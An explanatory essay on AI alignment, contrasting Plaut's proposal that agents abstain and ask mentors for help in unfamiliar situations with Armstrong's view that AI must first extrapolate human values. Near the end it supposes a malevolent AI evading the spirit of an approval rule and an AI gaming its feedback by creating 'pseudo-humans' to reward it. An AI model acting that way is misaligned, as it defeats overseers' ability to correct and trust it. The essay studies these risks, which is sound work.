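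Many learning algorithms begin by trying each option at least once. Liaw and Plaut prove that even one such trial can have an infinite expected loss if extreme situations are common enough. Caution also has limits, because if every situation is far from those seen in training, the policy might always earn a reward of 1 or might be disastrous, and the agent can only find out which by taking the risk.

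The algorithm abstains whenever a situation is further than ln T from the typical one, where T is the number of steps. For a million steps, that distance is about 14 units. It divides the region within that distance into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the rewards there show that the policy does harm. The agent will therefore make some mistakes, but only ones it can make up for over T steps. For any fixed distribution of situations, the average loss per step approaches zero as T grows, though very slowly when there are many features.

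The drawback of abstaining is that the agent learns nothing from it. A mentor's answer would make the next similar case easier, but an agent that abstains on inputs far from its training data will abstain on them every time. The algorithm also learns from the reward it observes, so it can't work out what people want if nobody provides that reward during deployment. And it needs a safe way to do nothing, which a car in fast traffic may not have.

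Even so, the option to quit can help current systems. Plaut reports an experiment in which language-model agents were told that they could quit, and should do so if they couldn't rule out harm. Safety scores rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

### Can an AI simply keep asking?

Plaut argues that no reward function designed or learned in advance can be right in every future situation. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on a clear counter and later finds a vase in the way. Its training data doesn't show whether breaking the vase is bad, good or unimportant. Designers could add vases to the training data, but they can't foresee everything, and situations may arise that weren't possible when training ended. Plaut concludes that agents should recognize unfamiliar situations and ask for help.

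Stuart Armstrong puts more weight on teaching an AI to extend human values to new situations by itself. In *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, he describes an alternative that he attributes to Rohin Shah. On this view, the AI only has to be "well-motivated", present the options and their consequences clearly, and ask people what they prefer, so it doesn't need to work out human values in advance. If the answer would depend on how the AI puts the question, it should ask people how they want to be asked.

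Armstrong objects that the wording of that further question matters too, and that knowing when to ask is hard. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but vital if a cat is trapped between the robot and the wall. In his view, an AI could choose when and how to ask much more easily if it already knew what people value, and it isn't clear that it could otherwise. It would also have to interpret the answers, which, as he and Mindermann had argued, requires assumptions about how people think.

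A commenter on the post replied that people manage this all the time. Alice can help Bob without knowing how he would extend his values to every new case. She could probably even help an alien, with some mistakes but no catastrophic ones. The answer in defence of Armstrong's position was that Alice would misread a sufficiently strange alien because she would project human assumptions onto it. The commenter agreed that she would have to be very conservative until she learned how the alien thinks, but saw no reason why an intelligent helper couldn't learn this. Language models seem closer to Alice helping Bob than to Alice helping the alien, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. That makes it more plausible that they can tell which questions matter to people, but it doesn't show that they will ask those questions.

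Armstrong's stronger argument is that asking is safe only if the AI is already well-motivated. A malevolent AI that had to obtain human approval would use all its abilities to get around the spirit of the rule. An AI that cared only about satisfying the rule might fill the universe with "pseudo-humans" who constantly gave it feedback. Armstrong thinks making an AI well-motivated takes much more knowledge of human values than people usually assume. Plaut doesn't expect caution to catch an agent that is already misaligned. The proposed remedy is to instil uncertainty about the objective during training, but the mentor theorems don't show how to do this, since their algorithm asks because its designers wrote it to ask.

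The two approaches also differ in how much human time they need. People spent 170 hours on the apple task, but any number of identical agents could use the resulting reward model. Agents that ask for help keep needing answers while in use, and more agents ask more questions unless they share the answers. Plaut argues that one person can supervise many agents if they ask only when they need help, but not if they need constant supervision. He concedes that this fails if there are too many agents per person. For high-stakes work, he would rather not deploy agents that people can't at least partly supervise, though he expects commercial pressure to deploy them anyway.

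Waiting for an answer is a problem only when the learner asks its question while in use. Plaut proposes that the agent do nothing, or follow some other safe fallback, until help arrives. This works better when a robot has stopped in front of a vase than when it has already knocked the vase off the counter.

Despite this disagreement, Armstrong and Shah both accept that an AI can be aligned without knowing all human values, as long as it knows enough to work out the rest when it needs to. Armstrong doubts that a feedback system alone can give the AI enough knowledge to start with. He suggests that other ways of learning values might first make an AI well-motivated enough to ask good questions, and that the answers could then improve both its knowledge of human values and its later questions.
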